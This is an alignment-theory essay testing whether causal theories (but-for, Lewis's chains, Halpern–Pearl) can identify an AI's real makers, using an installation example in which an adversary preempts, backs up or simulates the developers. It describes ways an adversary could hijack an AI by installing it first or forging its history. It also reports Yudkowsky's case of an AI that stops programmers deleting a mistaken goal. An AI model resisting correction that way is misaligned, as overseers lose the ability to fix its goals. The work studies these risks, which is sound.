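# Can theories of actual causation fix an AI's goal to its true origin?

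## Defining a goal by its cause, and the tools needed to test the idea

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and the events that brought it about, such as a particular fire and the spark that started it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried for decades to define it precisely but have not agreed on a definition. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, propose defining an AI's goal by its history, so that the AI pursues whatever the people who really made it, or who really use it, want. This proposal needs a test of who "really" caused something, and the test must still work when someone is trying to pass for the maker.

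### Pointing at a goal instead of describing it

The obvious way to give an AI a goal is to write it down, but an AI that takes the written goal as correct by definition has no reason to correct mistakes in it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of the problem, illustrates this with a series of short dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer objects that this is not what "love" meant, but the objection has no effect because nothing in the AI's goal mentions what the programmer meant. A patched version takes the objection into account and concludes that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system, which it could achieve by rewiring the programmer's brain. Each repair adds another description of the goal, which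 can be wrong in the same way.

An AI of this kind will also defend mistaken goals. Suppose it is certain of its three goals, and its programmers want to delete the third because they now see that it was a mistake. The AI compares the two possible futures by its current goals. All three are fulfilled if it stops the programmers, but only two if it lets them go ahead, so it stops them, however bad the third goal is.

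Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the AI treat the written goal as a possibly mistaken approximation to something outside the text. "Whoever wrote this letter" refers to a definite person even when the reader knows nothing else about the writer. Similarly, "what my makers wanted" can refer to what the makers in fact wanted, even if nobody, including the makers, could write it out. Alignment researchers call the wider strategy indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference, for instance to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

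*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 conference paper, formalizes the same idea. A human and a robot play a game in which both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. The robot therefore has good reason to learn what the human wants, but it does not need to work out who the human is, because the game's definition already labels one player as the human.

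Outside the game, somebody has to attach the label. A designer who replaces a description of human values with the phrase "what my makers wanted" no longer has to spell out what they wanted, but must now define "my makers". One of Yudkowsky's calculations shows how much can depend on identifying the makers correctly. An AI thinks that some action has a 90 percent chance of being "Friendly", his term for the property its programmers are trying to give it. The programmers type that the action is Friendly, and the probability rises to 99.86 percent. Had they typed the opposite, the probability that the action is unFriendly would have risen from 10 percent to 99.90 percent. A single typed sentence nearly settles whether the action is Friendly, but only on the assumption that the programmers typed it. If it came from an intruder who would have typed it whatever the action was, it carries no information,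 and the probability should stay at 90 percent.

Yudkowsky and Vanessa Kosoy have each proposed that an AI identify its makers by looking at causes. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would check whether its goals have a valid causal history. Under Kosoy's, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) calls Physicalist Superimitation, it would look for agents that could have prevented it from running at all.

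### The installation example

A much simpler case shows where such ideas run into trouble. An AI runs with the instruction "serve whoever installed you". Both the developers and an adversary who wants the AI for other purposes are able to install this instruction. H stands for the developers installing the instruction, A for the adversary installing it, and G for the AI running with it.

The instruction "serve whoever installed you" has the same wording whether the developers or an adversary installed it, so the AI cannot learn whom to serve by inspecting its own goal. The instruction's meaning depends entirely on the actual cause of G, whereas "make paperclips" means the same thing no matter who typed it in. The AI serves whichever party a causal test identifies as that cause. If the test identifies both, the AI has two principals who want incompatible things. If it identifies nobody, the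 instruction has no object, and it is hard to predict what a capable system would do with it.

The adversary can play any of three roles.

As a *backup*, the adversary has placed a program on the server that will install the instruction at midnight unless the developers have already done so. The developers install it at noon, so the program never acts. A good test should return only the developers, because the adversary would have installed the instruction but contributed nothing to it.

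As a *preemptor*, the adversary installs the instruction at eleven. The developers arrive at noon, find the AI already running with exactly the words they had meant to give it, and leave without installing anything. A good test should identify the adversary as the cause, even if the developers don't like that result. The two cases have the same structure, with the adversary and the developers swapped. A test based only on structure therefore cannot pick the developers in both, and a test that used the names would need to specify in advance whom to favour.

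The adversary, acting as a *simulator*, builds a false history. The AI runs inside a computation whose logs, messages and clocks all show the developers installing it at noon. A good test should return the adversary when applied to the actual facts, but it will return the developers when applied to the history the AI can see, without any error in causal reasoning.

### Variables, equations and interventions

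Describing these cases exactly requires a way of writing down who could affect what, and it helps to be clear about which kind of causal claim is at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "The drought caused the famine", which is about one drought and one famine, with "Drowsy driving causes crashes", which is about drowsy driving in general. The first is a claim of actual causation. A general claim doesn't settle a particular one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether a father's thirty years of smoking caused his lung cancer. Even if smoking causes lung cancer, asbestos could have caused this particular cancer. The question "who installed this AI?" is also about a single occasion, so statistics on how often intruders take over servers can affect how likely an answer is but can't settle it.

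The standard tool is the causal model, in the form that the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, set out. A model has a set of variables, each with a range of possible values. In the simplest cases a variable has the value 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not. Their first example is a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. It has a variable F for the fire, L for the lightning and ML for the match, and one equation for the fire:

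F = L ∨ ML

The sign ∨ means "or", so F is 1 if at least one of L and ML is 1. Below, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". As in a computer program, the equals sign means that the right-hand side sets the value of the left-hand side, not the reverse.

Some variables get their values from outside the model. Halpern and Pearl use these variables for background conditions, such as whether the wood is dry and whether there is enough oxygen for the match to light. A context assigns a value to each of these variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables, because solving the equations in order gives exactly one solution.

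An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. In the fire model, setting L to 0 turns the equation for the fire into F = ML, which describes the forest without the lightning but with nothing else disturbed. An intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Setting F to 0 therefore leaves L as it was, since the lightning would still have struck if something had put the fire out.

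Halpern and Pearl's definition finds causes using a model that already contains causal information, which may seem circular. They reply that the model's equations express general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and that the definition uses this knowledge to answer questions about single events, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000. This is a fair reply, but it means that somebody must already have the general knowledge, which will matter a good deal for an AI asking about its own origin.

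### The but-for test, and how a backup defeats it

The oldest test for an actual cause is to ask what would have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl trace it to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In law it is called the but-for test. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, say that one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Interventions make this definition exact. In a given model and context, the event X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if both events occur and there is some other value x′ such that setting X to x′ gives Y a value different from y.

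The simplest model of the installation example leaves the adversary out. A background variable U records whether the developers decide to install the AI, and there are two equations:

H = U  
G = H

In the context U = 1, H = 1 and so G = 1, meaning that the developers install the instruction and the AI runs with it. To test whether the developers' action is a cause, we replace the first equation with H = 0 and keep the second, which gives G = 0. The AI would not have run without the developers, so the test correctly identifies H = 1 as a but-for cause of G = 1. The test is also correct in the other direction. Setting G to 0 leaves H at 1, so the test does not count the AI's running as a cause of its own installation.

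Now bring in the adversary as a backup. Let R be 1 if the adversary's program is in place on the server, and let two background variables, U₁ and U₂, fix whether the developers install and whether the program is there:

H = U₁  
R = U₂  
A = R ∧ ¬H  
G = H ∨ A

The third equation means that the adversary's program installs the instruction exactly when the program is in place and the developers have not acted. In the context where U₁ and U₂ are both 1, the developers install the instruction, the program stays idle and the AI runs. The table gives the result of each intervention.

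| Set by hand | H | R | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H = 0 and R = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the developers no longer stops the AI from running, because the program would take their place, so H = 1 is not a but-for cause. R = 1 is not one either, since the AI also runs without the program. The adversary's own act is not a candidate because it never took place. The test therefore identifies nobody, and an AI that relied on it would conclude that it has no installer.

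Philosophers call this pattern preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds fire. Had the first not fired, the second would have killed the dictator anyway. Almost everyone judges that the first assassin is a cause of the death and the second is not, though the entry notes that Beckers and Vennekens deny that the successful party in such cases is a cause. Whatever its merits in metaphysics, their view is of little use to an AI instructed to "serve whoever installed you", because it implies that the AI has no installer even when the developers plainly installed it.

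This failure is serious for alignment because an adversary could make the developers fail the test without touching the AI, just by being ready to act. The developers pass when R = 0 and fail when R = 1, although the program did nothing in either case. The failure also protects an adversary who acts first. If the adversary installed the goal and the developers would have done so an hour later, the developers' readiness would keep the test from identifying the adversary as a cause.

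Applying the but-for test to groups also gives the wrong answer. The AI does not run if both H and R are 0 (last line of the table), so the developers and the waiting program pass the test together. This makes the adversary a joint installer of an AI that it had no part in installing. The best-known repair is the Halpern–Pearl definition, which asks the but-for question while holding certain other variables at their actual values.

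### What a theory of actual causation takes as given

The two calculations could describe the same day. Someone who has never heard of the adversary writes down G = H and concludes that the developers installed the AI. Someone who knows about the waiting program writes down the longer model and finds no installer. Both have the actual values of H and G right, but they differ over what would have happened without the developers, which a log of who did what at noon does not record. Here the better informed person is the one who gets the wrong answer, which is good evidence that the test is at fault. In the simulator case, the AI gets the wrong answer even if the test is perfect, because its model is false.

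A theory of actual causation works like a function that takes a model and a context as input and returns a list of causes. An adversary can therefore get a false output by tampering with the input. A preemptor who forges the server's logs tampers with the context, so the AI has the right equations but believes that the developers acted and the adversary did not. A simulator can also tamper with the model's equations. A better definition of "cause" does not protect against either kind of tampering.

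Halpern and Pearl acknowledge this dependence on a model. On their account, a claim that one event caused another holds only relative to a particular model and context, and two closely related models can lead to opposite conclusions. They consider this an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world, a question people often argue about in court. The comparison with a court is reasonable for the backup and the preemptor, because investigators can search the server for a waiting program or compare the logs with other records. It works much less well for the simulator, which supplies everything the AI sees, whereas a judge hears evidence from more than one side.

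Asking for "the correct model" doesn't work either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, no situation has a uniquely correct one. Philosophers are still debating what makes a model good enough to trust, and McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, treats that as a research question in its own right. A model can leave out a great deal and still be accurate in what it includes, but what it leaves out can change the verdict, as with G = H on the day of the waiting program.

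The function itself is not settled either. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, note that existing definitions give conflicting answers on the standard test cases. There is no independent way to decide among them. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) concedes that nobody can show that such a definition is intuitively sound, except perhaps by examples. This is less discouraging for the installation example, because the examples there have practical consequences that help us judge a definition. A definition that lets a bystander cancel the developers' claim is a bad one for this purpose, whatever its other merits.

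Even if the definition is right and the model is true, the output is only a list of causes, and the list will be longer than anyone wants. If the AI needs electricity, the last equation of the simplest model becomes G = H ∧ E, where E stands for the power supply, and the but-for test then returns the power company along with the developers. A fuller model would add the investors who paid for the project and the teacher who got the lead developer interested in computers. All of them are causes of the AI's running, but hardly anyone would want the AI to take orders from the power company. The word "installed" in the instruction is meant to narrow the list, but the causal theory doesn't define that word. The preemptor did install the AI, so an AI that correctly identifies and obeys the preemptor has followed its instruction. Developers who want a different result have to say which causes carry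 authority, for example by writing "serve the people who work at this company". This is again a description that they could get wrong, but describing a few dozen people is much easier than describing everything they value.

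## Early preemption: a backup that is cut off in time

The but-for test compares the developers' act with the running AI and ignores everything in between. The main repairs look at the steps in between, so the model of the backup case has to include them. Let H now stand for the developers sending their installer to the server, and A for the adversary having a program in place there (the shorter model called this R). D stands for the developers' installer running and B for the adversary's installer running:

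H = 1  
A = 1  
D = H  
B = A ∧ ¬H  
G = D ∨ B

The developers' installer runs if they send it. The adversary's installer runs only if its program is in place and the developers have sent nothing. Either installer is enough to start the AI. Philosophers call this early preemption because the developers block the backup when they send their installer, before that installer has started the AI.

| Set by hand | H | A | D | B | G |
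|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H = 0 and B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the shorter model, the AI still runs when H is 0, so G does not depend on H. The AI stops running only in the last two lines of the table, and each is the basis of a well-known repair.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

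Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, wanted a theory that distinguishes genuine causes from preempted ones, which he thought older accounts based on regularities could not do. He agreed that but-for dependence is enough for causation but denied that causation requires it. On his definition, one event causes another if a chain of actual events leads from the first to the second, with each event depending on the one before it.

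The developers pass this test in two steps. D depends on H, because their installer would not have run if they had not sent it. G depends on D, because setting D to 0 leaves H at 1, which keeps the adversary's installer idle, so the AI does not run. H = 1 is therefore a cause of G = 1, even though G does not depend on H directly. The adversary fails the test because no chain of dependence can start from A. B is 0 whether A is 0 or 1, so setting A to 0 changes nothing else in the model.

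An obvious objection to the second step is that if the developers' installer had not run, it would have been because they never sent it. The adversary's program would then have taken over and the AI would have run anyway, so G does not depend on D and the chain breaks. Lewis considered this objection and rejected its first claim. He would say that if the installer had not run, the developers would still have sent it, but it would somehow have failed to start.

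Lewis's reason comes from his theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its "then" clause is true in the possible worlds most like ours where its "if" clause is true. A world that matches ours until just before noon, when an installer fails to start, is more like ours than one in which the developers' whole morning went differently. Lewis gives the example of a barometer. He thinks it sounds better to say that if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been faulty, than to say that the air pressure would have been higher.

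Backtracking is reasoning from a missing effect back to a missing cause, and Lewis's chains work only without it. Causal models rule it out automatically, since an intervention on D doesn't change H. But Halpern and Pass note that people do backtrack, even when judging what caused what. An investigator who finds that no installer ran at noon can reasonably conclude that nobody sent one. This is a good way to work out what happened, but an AI that used it inside Lewis's test would fail to trace its goal to its own developers whenever an adversary was waiting.

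### Chains that lead too far

Lewis's definition makes causation transitive, so if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. Transitivity extends the developers' causal role from H to G, but it has also drawn more counterexamples than any other part of the theory.

In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived the approaching boulder without ducking. By this chain of dependence, the boulder caused the hiker to survive, which hardly anyone believes. Halpern and Pearl discuss another of Hall's cases. A doctor treats Billy on Monday for a disease that isn't fatal, so Tuesday's doctor does not treat him again. A second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, which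 is a cause of Billy's being alive. But Billy would also have been alive without Monday's treatment, because a dose on Tuesday would have been dangerous only if he had already had one on Monday.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies from defenders of transitivity. Some counterexamples seem to rely on a change in the middle event between the first causal link and the second. For example, potassium salts turn a fire purple and the purple fire ignites something nearby, but the salts did not cause the ignition. L. A. Paul answers that the salts caused the flame's colour, while the flame's contact with the material caused the ignition, so the two links have different middle events. This reply does not help with the boulder, where ducking is the middle event in both links. For cases like that, Lewis accepted the conclusion. He argued that boulders generally prevent hikers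 from carrying on, but this one caused the ducking that saved the hiker, and that people who deny it was a cause are confusing the general tendency with the single case.

Lewis's reply may be tenable in metaphysics, but it has an awkward result for an AI looking for its installer. Suppose an adversary attacks the server, and the developers notice and move the installation to a safe machine, where the AI runs. Without the attack, they would have used the original server and the AI would have run just the same. The move depended on the attack, and once the attack was under way, the AI's running depended on the move, so by Lewis's definition the failed attack is a cause of the AI's running. The word "installed" might still keep the attacker off the final list, as it is supposed to do with the power company. But then more depends on that word, and the initial list of causes still includes someone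 who tried to stop the installation.

In *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, Hitchcock (2001) also questions whether transitivity explains our judgements. In his example of early preemption, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. To find Lewis's chain, we have to think of the bullet in flight, which the story never mentions, and imagine it vanishing in mid-air after the trainee has fired. In the boulder case, the chain is explicit. If people judged by chains, they would recognise causation more easily in the boulder case than in the assassin case, but they find it harder.

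### Holding the backup still

Hitchcock offers a simpler explanation of why the trainee is a cause. If the trainee had not shot, and the supervisor still had not shot, the victim would have lived. Likewise, if the developers had sent nothing, and the adversary's installer still had not run, the AI would not have run (the last line of the table). This explanation needs no chain and doesn't assume that causation is transitive. It works even in a model that leaves out D, the counterpart of the bullet.

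Hitchcock turned this into a definition by looking at one route at a time. A route is a sequence of variables from the candidate cause to the effect, each of which appears in the equation for the next. The route is active if the effect depends on the candidate cause when we hold the variables on the other routes at their actual values. In the installation model, the route from H through D to G is active because G depends on H when B is held at 0. Hitchcock counts an event as a cause if at least one active route leads from it to the effect.

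However, Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that looking at single routes can miss an obvious cause. Suppose there is no adversary and one command from the developers starts two installers, either of which is enough to make the AI run. Without the command the AI would not have run, so the developers pass even the but-for test. But when we examine the first installer's route, we hold the second installer at 1, and the AI runs regardless of the command. The same happens when we examine the second installer's route. Neither route is active, so the developers don't count as a cause, even though nobody else did anything. A better definition must let us choose which variables to hold fixed, including none.

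### The Halpern–Pearl definition and its revisions

The Halpern–Pearl definition leaves this open, and its three versions differ in what they allow us to suppose about the other variables. Halpern and Pearl explain the difficulty with two fires advancing on a house. The first fire burns the house down, and the second would have done so a little later. The loss of the house depends on the first fire if we suppose that firefighters would have arrived after the first fire reached the house but before the second did. It also depends on the second fire if we suppose that the first had never started, but allowing that supposition would make every idle backup count as a cause.

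The 2001 version is generous. Halpern and Pearl let us pick a set of variables, W, and set them to any values we like, including values they never had. The candidate must then meet two conditions:

- (a) With W set this way, changing the candidate removes the effect.
- (b) With W set this way and the candidate left as it was, the effect still occurs, and it goes on occurring if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

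The developers pass if we set A to 0. With the adversary's program gone, the AI runs exactly when the developers send their installer, and (b) still holds if we return D or B to its actual value. For the adversary, the corresponding choice is to set H to 0. The AI then runs exactly when the adversary's program is in place, so (a) holds. But (b) fails, because we may return B to its actual value of 0, and then neither installer runs and the AI does not run, although A is still 1. The waiting program could have brought the AI about only through an installer that in fact stayed idle. No other choice of W lets the adversary pass.

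Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case that this version gets wrong. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man does not fire. A third man loads his own gun and kills a prisoner with it. The 2001 version lets us suppose that the second man fired and the third did not. The prisoner would then die only if the first man had loaded the gun, so the loading counts as a cause of the death even though nobody fired that gun. For an AI's origin, this would be like crediting someone who wrote an installer that nobody ran. The 2005 version requires that the effect still occur when we make only some of the supposed changes. If we suppose only that the third man did not fire, the prisoner lives even though the first man loaded the gun, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

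In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) conceded that the revised definition still conflicted with most people's judgements in some cases. He concluded that causation must involve more than the equations, and proposed adding information about what normally happens. One case behind this line of work is bogus prevention. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. The victim survives. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition both count the antidote as a cause of survival, because it would have made the difference if there had been poison.

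In an election example from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the seventeen people who voted for A are causes of the victory and the two who voted for B are not, which seems right. But if we add a third candidate who gets no votes, the two people who voted for B become causes of A's victory. This is because we can suppose that eight of A's voters switched to the third candidate, and then one of B's voters switching too would have produced a tie.

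In all these cases the trouble came from supposing things that never happened, such as poison in the coffee or votes for an unpopular candidate. Halpern removed the source of the problem in 2015. We may still hold other variables fixed while we change the candidate, but only at the values they really had. The definition then becomes much shorter. Given a model and a context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

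- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happen.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is needed because X may be one variable or several. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The set W, its actual values and the alternative value x′ together form a *witness*. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause. Condition (b) is no longer needed, because holding variables at their actual values cannot change what actually happened.

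### The verdicts on the developers and the adversary

To test the developers, take B as the only member of W. Its actual value is 0, since the adversary's installer never ran. Now set H to 0 and hold B at 0:

D = H = 0  
B = 0  
G = D ∨ B = 0

The AI does not run, so AC2 holds. AC1 holds because the developers sent their installer and the AI ran, and AC3 holds automatically for a single variable. So H = 1 is a cause of G = 1.

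To test whether the adversary is a cause, we set A to 0. B stays at 0, H and D stay at 1, and the AI still runs. Holding any of these variables at its actual value makes no difference, because each already has that value. No witness exists, so A = 1 is not a cause.

The definition also corrects the but-for test's mistake of treating the group of developers and waiting program as joint installers. Removing both parties does stop the AI, but H alone satisfies AC2, so AC3 excludes the pair, and the adversary is not part of any cause. If both installers had run at the same moment, neither party alone would be a cause, and the 2015 version would count their two acts together as one cause. An AI that served everyone with a share in its cause would then have two principals.

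All three Halpern–Pearl versions give the same verdicts on the backup, and so do several rival definitions. Lee and Bareinboim judge that every Halpern–Pearl version gets preemption right, and their own definition, which adds a production requirement, gives the same answer.

Holding B at 0 lets us ask a but-for question *given* a true fact. Halpern and Pass defend the method on this ground, though they admit that fixing some variables at their actual values looks ad hoc at first, and they show that people need such questions elsewhere. Suppose that a person's gender affects a lender's decision both through salary and through prejudice about who repays loans. To find the effect of gender through salary alone, we hold the lender's view of the applicant's reliability fixed and vary gender. Likewise, we ask whether the AI would have run without the developers, given that the adversary's installer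 did not run. The method isn't circular, because AC2 lets us try every set of variables, so we don't need to know who the cause is before choosing what to hold fixed.

Halpern acknowledges that the method goes wrong in at least one kind of case. In a variant of the bodyguard story, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under all three versions. But the antidote only neutralised a danger that it had brought about. An adversary could use this to become a cause of the AI's running, by taking one action that both triggers a threat to the AI and blocks it. The action would count as a cause even though the AI would have run just as well without it.

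Halpern's remedy is to reject witnesses that describe abnormal situations, such as an assassin who uses poison with no reason to. But the developers' witness is peculiar too, because in it the developers have sent nothing and the adversary's program is in place but does nothing. We can keep this witness and reject the assassin's if we judge a program's failure to run to be more normal than a poisoning without a motive, but the equations don't contain that judgement.

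An adversary might also influence this judgement. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) examines a series of definitions by Andreas and Günther, the most recent of which use a condition about what is normal, or "deviant", to get preemption right. Beckers points out that these definitions get cases wrong when the backup is not deviant. If backup installers were standard equipment on the server, the developers would no longer count as a cause, even though their own act had not changed. An adversary would then have good reason to make the waiting program look routine. The plain 2015 definition is safer here, though it sometimes counts a person as a cause for averting a threat of their own making.

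### When the adversary acts first

Now exchange the roles, so that the adversary is the preemptor and installs first. H = 1 now means that the developers are ready to install and A = 1 that the adversary has sent an installer:

H = 1  
A = 1  
B = A  
D = H ∧ ¬A  
G = D ∨ B

To test the adversary, we hold D at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0. Neither installer runs and G becomes 0, so A = 1 is a cause. To test the developers, we set H to 0. Nothing else changes, so there is no witness and H = 1 is not a cause. The definition identified the developers when they acted first, and it now correctly identifies the adversary. Lewis's chains give the same result, since G depends on B and B depends on A.

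This test is better for the developers in one respect. It identifies whoever actually installed the AI, whereas under the but-for test the developers' own readiness to install it obscured the adversary's role. No one now gains anything by merely standing by. But if the adversary installs the AI first, the AI will serve the adversary. The adversary therefore still has a reason to act before the developers do, and an hour's head start may be enough.

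Refining the definition further will not change this, because the adversary's claim is true. The developers may feel that the AI is really theirs, since they meant to give it exactly the same instruction and perhaps spent years building it. If T stands for the developers training the AI, the last equation becomes G = T ∧ (D ∨ B), and T = 1 is a but-for cause of the AI's running. The full list of causes therefore includes the developers for the training and the adversary for the installation, and the theory does not rank one above the other. Lewis likewise meant his own analysis to capture a "broad and nondiscriminatory concept of causation", and he declined to say how people single out one cause as the real one.

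The developers therefore need something from outside the theory, such as permission, ownership or consent, to deny the adversary authority over the AI. If their instruction already names the company's staff as the people to serve, they could add the sentence "If anyone else installed you, stop and report it." The causal test then serves as an alarm instead of deciding whom the AI obeys. The 2015 definition is useful here because it correctly identifies the preemptor, whom the but-for test would miss. An adversary who wrote the instruction would leave that sentence out, so it protects only an AI that already has it when the adversary arrives. Even then, an adversary who only wanted to keep the AI from working could do so by installing it first.

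## Late preemption: two complete attempts, of which one arrives first

In early preemption, the adversary's program stays idle once the developers have sent their installer. But both parties can also act at once, as in the best-known example in this literature, where Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. A moment later, Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle stood. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it.

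Hardly anyone doubts that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. But the philosopher Stephen Yablo, whose version of the story in *De Facto Dependence* uses a window, notes that the two throws seem equal in but-for dependence. Either throw alone would have broken the window, and without either, it would not have broken.

In the counterpart for the installation example, both parties send an installer to the server at noon. The server starts the AI from the first installer to arrive and locks out any other. The developers' installer arrives one second before the adversary's. H and A now stand for the developers and the adversary sending their installers, and D and B for each installer reaching the server while it is still open:

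H = 1  
A = 1  
D = H  
B = A ∧ ¬D  
G = D ∨ B

This model differs by only one symbol from the model of early preemption, where the fourth equation was B = A ∧ ¬H. In that model, the developers' decision to send an installer was enough to stop the adversary's, but here their installer has to arrive to stop it.

| Set by hand | H | A | D | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
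| H = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 0 and B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two cases differ in the line for D = 0. In the early case, the AI did not run if the developers' installer failed, because the adversary's program had already stopped. In the late case, the server is still open, so the adversary's installer starts the AI. D still depends on H, but G no longer depends on D, so Lewis's chain of dependence lacks its second link.

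Looking for a different link doesn't help, because in late preemption the backup takes over wherever we interrupt the successful process, as Yablo explains in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*. There would again be a chain of dependence if the server locked when an installer arrived but took another minute to start the AI. A crash during that minute would leave the adversary locked out and the AI not running, so G would depend on the start-up, which would depend on H. Whether Lewis's original theory can identify the developers therefore depends on a detail of how the server works, which seems a poor basis for deciding whom an AI should serve.

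### Fragile events

An obvious reply is that Billy's rock would have caused a different shattering, slightly later and with the glass breaking a little differently. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis called an event fragile if a small change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event. If the shattering is very fragile, Suzy's throw passes the but-for test, because that exact shattering would not have occurred without it.

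This is sometimes right. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, gives the example of the outlaw Ned Kelly, who would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him. The hanging still caused his death, since he would otherwise have died a different death. But people do not usually treat events as that fragile. Lewis once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. If a talk can move by two months and remain the same event, it is hard to insist that a bottle's shattering becomes a different event when it comes a fraction of a second later.

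The more serious objection is that fragile events have far too many causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects when and how he or she dies, so the dinner becomes a cause of the death. A distant planet becomes a cause of the shattering because its gravity slightly bends the path of Suzy's rock. Billy's rock also pulls on Suzy's, so it becomes a cause too, which is the result the repair was meant to avoid. In the installation example, the adversary's installer uses network capacity and slightly slows the developers' installer. The AI would have started a little sooner without the adversary, so the adversary is a cause of the AI starting exactly when it did.

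L. A. Paul proposed putting the timing into the test rather than into the event. On her version, one event depends on another if, without the other, it would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. The developers pass this test because without them the AI would have started a second later, but the adversary fails because it only slowed things down. Lewis, with Paul's agreement, then widened "later" to "at a different time", because he saw no good reason to count events that hasten an effect as causes but not events that delay it. The adversary passes this wider test. So does rain in an example of Jonathan Bennett's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, where rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay, but not that it caused the fire.

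For an AI looking for its installer, Paul's narrower test is safer, but an adversary could still exploit it. The adversary could clear other traffic off the network so that the developers' installer arrives sooner. The AI would then start earlier, and under Paul's test the adversary would count as one of the causes of its start.

Lewis responded to the problem of too many causes by comparing how much difference each one makes. Billy's rock makes some difference to the shattering, but Suzy's makes a much larger one, and people ignore the small difference just as they call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. He later built this comparison into a theory of influence, based on how changes in the cause would change the effect. If Billy's throw made roughly as much difference as Suzy's, Lewis would call it a joint cause. This is reasonable for rocks but not for installers. If the adversary's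 traffic delays the developers' installer by three seconds, the developers' installer may still arrive one second before the adversary's. Without the developers, the AI would have started one second later, and without the adversary, three seconds earlier. The adversary made the larger difference to the timing, but it only slowed the developers' installation and did not install anything itself.

The effect may also occur at the same time either way, as in a variant Yablo mentions with a "smart rock". This is much easier to arrange with software than with rocks. An adversary could write an installer that finishes at the moment the developers' installer would have finished. Since both installers carry the same instruction, the same AI would start, and even under the most fragile description, its start would not depend on the developers.

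Lee and Bareinboim think that the complaint about fragility confuses how much detail a model contains with how much detail a question requires. Someone who asks why the bottle shattered wants to know why it shattered instead of staying whole, so differences of a millisecond are irrelevant. If the manner of the outcome matters, the modeller can give the outcome variable more values. In their example, two clients, Alice and Bob, each send a file to a server, and Alice sends hers first. The outcome variable records whose file the server ends up with. If the server locks after the first file, it keeps Alice's, and only Alice is a cause. If later files overwrite earlier ones, it keeps Bob's, and only Bob is a cause. If it merges the files, both are causes. The but-for test alone gives all three verdicts.

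We can treat the AI the same way by letting G record whether it is running from the developers' copy or the adversary's. Without the developers, it would have been running from the adversary's copy, so the developers are a but-for cause of its running from their copy. This result is correct, and it shows that an adversary should aim to arrive last if the server overwrites earlier copies. But to assign G a value, we must already know whose copy the AI is running from, and once we know that, we learn little more from a theory of causation.

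### Quasi-dependence

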